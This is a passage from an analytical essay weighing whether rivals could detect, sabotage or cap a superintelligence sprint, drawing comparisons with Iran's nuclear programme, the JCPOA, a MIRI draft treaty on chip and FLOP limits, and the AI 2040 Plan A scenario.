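Speed would matter less if rivals could keep up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, with no sudden jump by either side. They add that China could probably steal an American model, because a trained model is a set of files. On this view, neither country would gain a large enough lead to dominate the other, and neither would need to attack.

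Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a very large one. In the worked example, a leader with a tenfold speed-up would reach superintelligence just as a rival six months behind became ready to start its own recursion. With a hundredfold speed-up, the leader would reach it more than five months before the rival was ready.

Theft could reduce the gap, and a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article counts it as a form of sabotage for that reason. But Delaney notes that China might remain behind even with identical models, because it is short of chips to run them. He also notes that if progress is too fast, China may not notice until it is too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. MAIM therefore depends on a pace between the two. The six-month gap is reassuring only if progress stays gradual, which is disputed.

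### Missed sprints and false alarms

All the times in the worked example assume that rivals notice a recursion on its first day. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers describes two errors they could make. They could miss a real sprint, perhaps because their spies overlooked a new model architecture. Or they could mistake something harmless for a sprint, as the United States might if China bought advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. The first error could let a rival become dominant, and the second could start a needless conflict.

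A short recursion makes it harder to avoid both false alarms and acting too late, because waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but uses up the time available to act. Arnold thinks the pressure to act early could reinforce itself, with each side considering an early attack because it expects the other to be considering one.

He also doubts that chips and datacenters are reliable signs of progress, since better algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much. His main example is R1, the model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and hardware than comparable American models required, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. R1 was nowhere near superintelligence, but it is a case of a government watching closely and still missing an important advance.

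The 2026 acceleration in AI research raises the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who thinks a very large part of it comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than using more of it. Satellites that can detect a new datacenter would miss a better algorithm running in an old one.

Nuclear programs sometimes left physical evidence. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman recalls how the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Paper filters on American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their country's monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence. Rehman expects superintelligence to have no equivalent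 of the filters, and thinks neither side's intelligence services could tell exactly when a recursion had begun.

The filters are an imperfect standard because they revealed a bomb that already existed, and such evidence would come too late to stop a sprint. The inspectors at Natanz are a better comparison for MAIM because they could measure enrichment while it was under way. No inspectors have comparable access to AI companies, so a rival would have to rely on spies or on whatever the companies chose to reveal.

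A government that judged American AI progress by the products on sale would underestimate it, because companies' internal models can be well ahead of their public ones. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Cotra and Denain also plot an unreleased OpenAI model, which they leave out of their trend.

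OpenAI published its loss record about nine months after the acceleration began in February 2026. That delay is longer than the whole recursion in the tenfold example. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. But foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, especially if security at the companies is as lax as Hendrycks and Khoja believe. Secrecy was also far from complete, because employees had told journalists about the unreleased models.

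### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to monitor than uranium in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and run through the whole economy. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell whether a use broke the rules, and because AI is used so widely, a close look would expose military and commercial secrets. States could accept inspectors in nuclear plants because those plants reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Inspecting an advanced AI model might require access to its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it.

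Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work on the same two properties and are more hopeful. They agree that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but think a superintelligence project would be different. It would need the largest datacenters, filled with chips that outsiders could identify as AI chips, and their construction would be easy to see by satellite. Until the project succeeded, it would also be separate from the rest of the economy, so monitoring it would expose few other secrets. They consider the project "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret".

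The disagreement is partly about what kind of AI development they have in mind. Vaynman and Volpe are writing about general-purpose AI that companies sell and armies adopt, whereas Katzke and Futerman imagine a dedicated state project. A Manhattan Project in the desert would be easy to find, but a recursion inside an existing company would be much harder to detect because it could use datacenters the company had built openly for commercial work. Abecassis argues that a model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that. He also worries that a state could advance in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

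Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required. The second condition is a greater concern now if efficiency gains caused much of the 2026 acceleration. But frontier training still depends on large datacenters, so their argument holds for finding sites where a sprint could happen.

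Vaynman and Volpe are less pessimistic about secrecy than their "dead zone" suggests. They expect major advances to be fairly visible because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise them, although they warn that this open activity could hide military work. The reports of powerful unreleased models weaken that expectation. Their strongest objection is about inspections, which a state has to permit, whereas spies don't need permission. But spies would still have to distinguish a recursion from ordinary research, and they couldn't learn when it had started from a map of a rival's datacenters.

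## Whether sabotage or agreed limits would buy time

Even if rivals noticed a sprint early enough, attacking it would help them only if it caused a useful delay. Iran's nuclear programme is the best available test, because outsiders have sabotaged it with software, bombed it in two wars and limited it by agreement.

### What the attacks did to Iran's capacity

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz by changing the speed at which they spun. David Abecassis writes in an essay for MIRI that it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. Enrichment time is inversely proportional to capacity, so if Iran lost 11% of the 5,060 centrifuges that the JCPOA allowed, a breakout starting with natural uranium would take about 16 months instead of 14. The delay would be shorter if Iran replaced the broken machines.

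The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage. Israel bombed nuclear sites for twelve days, and the United States hit three of them on June 22. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants.

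Iran's uranium may have fared better. In a June report to its board, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began. At about 50 kg per bomb, that is enough for almost nine. Raising one bomb's worth to 90% takes only about 63 SWU. A hidden plant with 200 second-generation centrifuges, at Heinonen's figure of 5 SWU a year each, could do that in

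63 / (200 × 5) years ≈ 23 days

Those 200 machines are fewer than 1% of the number destroyed. The calculation assumes that Iran has such a plant and can still reach the uranium, some of which it stored in tunnels at Isfahan that the bombing targeted. Even so, a state that keeps its enriched stock needs very little of its old capacity.

Estimates of the delay conflicted from the start. *Defense Department intelligence report* (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025) described an early American estimate of a few months, which President Trump rejected. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects most of the other estimates. The last row of the table comes from Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) and JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which draws on the same reporting.

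| Who | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A few months | Setback to the programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, Director of National Intelligence, June 2025 | Years | Rebuilding the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | Many years | Setback to building weapons |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, June 2025 | A matter of months | Resuming some enrichment |
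| Pentagon, July 2025 | One to two years | Setback to the programme |
| U.S. intelligence, May 2026 | 9–12 months, up from 3–6 before the strikes | Time to build a weapon |

Some of the estimates only seem to conflict because they concern different tasks. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* distinguishes rebuilding the whole programme from building one weapon. Iran might need years for the first and less than a year for the second. But the Israeli and American estimates in the last row both concern weapons, so this distinction can't reconcile them. The American figures imply that the strikes added about six months.

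The war that began on February 28, 2026 seems to have added little delay. American and Israeli forces focused on conventional military targets, and U.S. intelligence had not changed its estimate after two months of fighting, according to Reuters. The IAEA did observe damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant.

### What the attacks did to monitoring

Before June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's declared stock of uranium. They stopped work when the bombing started that month and left the country by the end of it. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed in September on procedures for inspectors to return, and cancelled the agreement in November. By June 2026 the IAEA had regained access to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not determine how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.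 Its evidence on the tunnels at Isfahan came partly from satellite images of vehicles near the entrance.

Inspectors have never visited the enrichment plant that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. They had planned to go the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) says Iran could rebuild at another tunnel complex, at Pickaxe Mountain.

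The attacks therefore probably lengthened Iran's breakout time from less than a week, at least at known sites. But they also made Iran harder to monitor, which lengthened reaction time because outsiders might now learn of an attempt late or not at all. Heinonen's "sneak-out" has become a more serious worry than a dash at a declared plant.

As of early December 2026, the two sides had not reached a settlement. They agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that set aside 60 days for talks on the nuclear programme and sanctions, but the talks ended in August without a deal. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported in November that large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but that Iran refused to send any of its enriched uranium abroad. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)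 reported that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi still held out the possibility of negotiations.

### Whether the threat of sabotage deters

Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up little worse off than if it had stopped. Abecassis also doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter states. Deterrence theory distinguishes denial, which convinces a state that its attempt will fail, from punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial, but Abecassis thinks it would delay the project rather than make it fail. In the two tabletop exercises he describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players often sabotaged each other's projects, but he had not seen them halt AI development.

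The disagreement can be put as an inequality. Let G be what a state expects to gain from a successful sprint, p the chance that sabotage defeats it, and C what the state loses in that case beyond what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. For a state that weighs only these three things, the threat deters if

p × C > (1 − p) × G

If C is close to zero, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, almost any chance of success makes a sprint worth trying. If G is ten times C, rivals must be able to defeat more than 10 sprints in 11 to deter one. Abecassis believes that G is enormous and p is well below 1, so rivals would have to increase C by threatening things unrelated to AI, which is far more dangerous. He allows that cautious leaders might be deterred at a lower p, but fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first would make them more willing to sprint.

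Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race, because having to protect its project slows it down. Limited attacks also show that rivals are willing to go further. If the state still refuses to negotiate and fortifies its datacenters, they argue, it shows that its intentions are belligerent and gives others better grounds for stronger action. They expect the combination of these pressures to deter a real government, because few would pursue superintelligence whatever the consequences.

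The point about costs is persuasive, but the one about intent is weaker. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A state might say this because it was hiding a bomb programme or because it feared that inspectors' reports would guide the next air strike. It would be just as hard to judge the intent of a government that moved its AI chips underground after a cyberattack.

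Both sides can also cite Iran's history. Stuxnet did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium, and Iran later enriched to 60% despite years of threats. Yet U.S. intelligence assessed in 2025 that it was not building a weapon. Fear of attack may have helped keep Iran at the threshold, though nobody outside its leadership can say how much. If so, the threat deterred Iran from taking the final step but not from developing the capability to take it, and AI developers may likewise do much of the work before starting recursive self-improvement.

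### What survives an attack

Iran kept its engineers' knowledge and perhaps most of its uranium. An AI developer could keep more, because it can store copies of a trained model in several places. The algorithms would survive in documents and in researchers' heads. MIRI's Abecassis notes that if someone corrupts a training run, the developer can return to the last good version, although it might not notice the damage immediately.

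Chips are harder to replace, which makes them the better target. Suppose a recursion has three months left to run, that its speed is proportional to the number of chips, and that an attack destroys no saved work. Then

new time remaining = old time remaining / (1 − share of chips destroyed)

An attack on the scale of Stuxnet, disabling 11% of the chips, would add about 11 days. Destroying half would add three months, and destroying 90% would add 27 months. The attacker would therefore have to disable nearly all the chips to gain years. Abecassis doubts that malware could do this, because different organisations operate different hardware and could cut the power once they noticed an attack. A government could also take over chips from commercial cloud services to replace its losses.

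Blocking the supply of new chips would make the damage from sabotage last longer, and if the supply chains are as fragile as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, AI projects are more vulnerable to this than Iran was. But the attacker would also lose information, because the attacked government would have strong reasons to stop AI companies from publishing results and their employees from talking to journalists. The next sprint might then be as hard to track as Iran's uranium is now.

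### Capping the inputs instead

The JCPOA lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year by capping centrifuges, enriched uranium and enrichment levels. That gain is larger than the six months U.S. intelligence attributes to the 2025 strikes, and inspectors could check that Iran was keeping to the limits. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 figures include the time to build a weapon, and Iran had a much larger stock of highly enriched uranium when the strikes came. The limits also depended on Iran's consent, which the United States lost some time after leaving the deal.

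A similar method for AI would cap chips and training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such a treaty at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The limits on training use FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs:

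- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, there is no restriction on the size of the run.

The treaty's upper limit is strict enough that it would forbid repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Existing models could stay in use.

Coalition members would also find existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. If a state broke the rules, the response would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could extend to sabotaging its project as a last resort.

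| Limit in the JCPOA | Counterpart in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Number of centrifuges | Limit on unmonitored chips |
| Enrichment level | Limit on the size of training runs |
| Research on better centrifuges | Ban on research towards superintelligence |
| Stock of enriched uranium | None for models that already exist |

Iran could reduce its stockpile of enriched uranium by shipping some abroad, but a government that handed over an AI model could keep a copy. Any government that broke a treaty limiting AI would therefore start with the best models it had when the treaty took effect.

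### How long a violator would need

Scher and colleagues use the term "breakout time" when they consider the objection that their treaty leaves too many chips in existence. A country that ignored the treaty might be able to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If states instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to keep the benefits of current AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

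The table gives an illustrative calculation of how much depends on the number of chips, comparing the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored with a seized or hidden cluster of 100,000 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the calculation assumes that training uses half of that.

| Size of training run | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 2 weeks | 3 minutes |
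| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 400 years | 23 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4,000 years | 8 months |

These times are for a single training run, and superintelligence might take a larger run or several. But they show that the chip limit puts large runs out of reach of a small secret project. The treaty's main protection against a government that seizes its own monitored datacenters is that inspectors would notice at once. Other states would then need a response they could carry out in days or weeks.

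Taking away all chips also has a drawback. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner a modest advantage in a world full of datacenters, but a very large one if everyone else had given up their chips.

The time gained from a pause also depends on how many countries join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might give it about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably give them a couple of years before someone else caught up.

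### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A chip performs the same number of operations each year, but developers learn to do more with them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued under a fixed cap,

time needed after t years = time needed at the start / 3ᵗ

A violation that would take 12 months when the treaty began would take four months a year later, six weeks after two years and two weeks after three. To keep the time at 12 months, negotiators would have to cut the limit of 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three.

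The JCPOA had a milder version of this problem. If Iran had replaced all its permitted centrifuges with second-generation machines, its capacity would have risen five- to sixfold. At the rate above, AI developers would match that gain in about 19 months without building anything. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once.

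This is why their treaty restricts research as well as chips. They think enforcement is possible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Monitoring researchers seems harder than counting centrifuges, because a researcher can have a useful idea without a datacenter, although testing it at scale would require one.

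### A slower race in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story about how the United States and China could slow AI development together. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list and a road map rather than another prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants about a decade of slower and more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

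The AI 2040 plan depends on tracking chips and monitoring datacenters. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes the plan's aim as a world where no state can safely turn a large cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. The plan would also let companies and countries that are behind catch up, so a violator would start with a smaller lead. That could make cheating less rewarding even if it remained fast. The ten years gained in the story are the delay if the agreement holds, not the time a violator would need to reach superintelligence after breaking it.

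Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let the world's computing power keep growing while trying to hold back algorithmic progress. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, an organisation that worked on the project, suggested the reverse. He thought heavy restrictions on chip supply would slow algorithmic progress too, and might buy 15 to 30 years by themselves. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on computing power. If that is even roughly right, a cap on chips would lose its effect much more slowly than the threefold rate implies. A critic in the same discussion expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would defeat either plan.

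Verification is the more immediate difficulty. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power. By the project's own assessment, many of the tools needed do not exist yet. Coverage of 99% is also less safe than it sounds, because if the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the missing 1% would be 200,000, twice the larger cluster in the table above. JCPOA inspectors had an easier job because they were watching a few declared plants in one country.

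### A compulsory wait between models

A government could also slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Outside testers and the companies' own evaluators could use that time to look for dangers.

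Fixed waits matter most when research is fastest. Suppose a recursion passes through five generations of AI, and research stops for a wait after each of the first four. The waits would add 240 to 360 days in total. At a tenfold speed-up, the six-month recursion in the earlier example would take 14 to 18 months. At a hundredfold speed-up, an 18-day recursion would take from eight and a half months to just over a year, which is close to the standard that negotiators set for Iran.

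The real gain would be smaller, because older models could continue the research while the new one waited. A company might also divide a large advance into steps too small to count as "much stronger". And the rule would bind companies only as long as their government wanted it to. A government that decided to sprint could exempt its own project, and foreign rivals could not be sure the wait was still in force without some way of checking.
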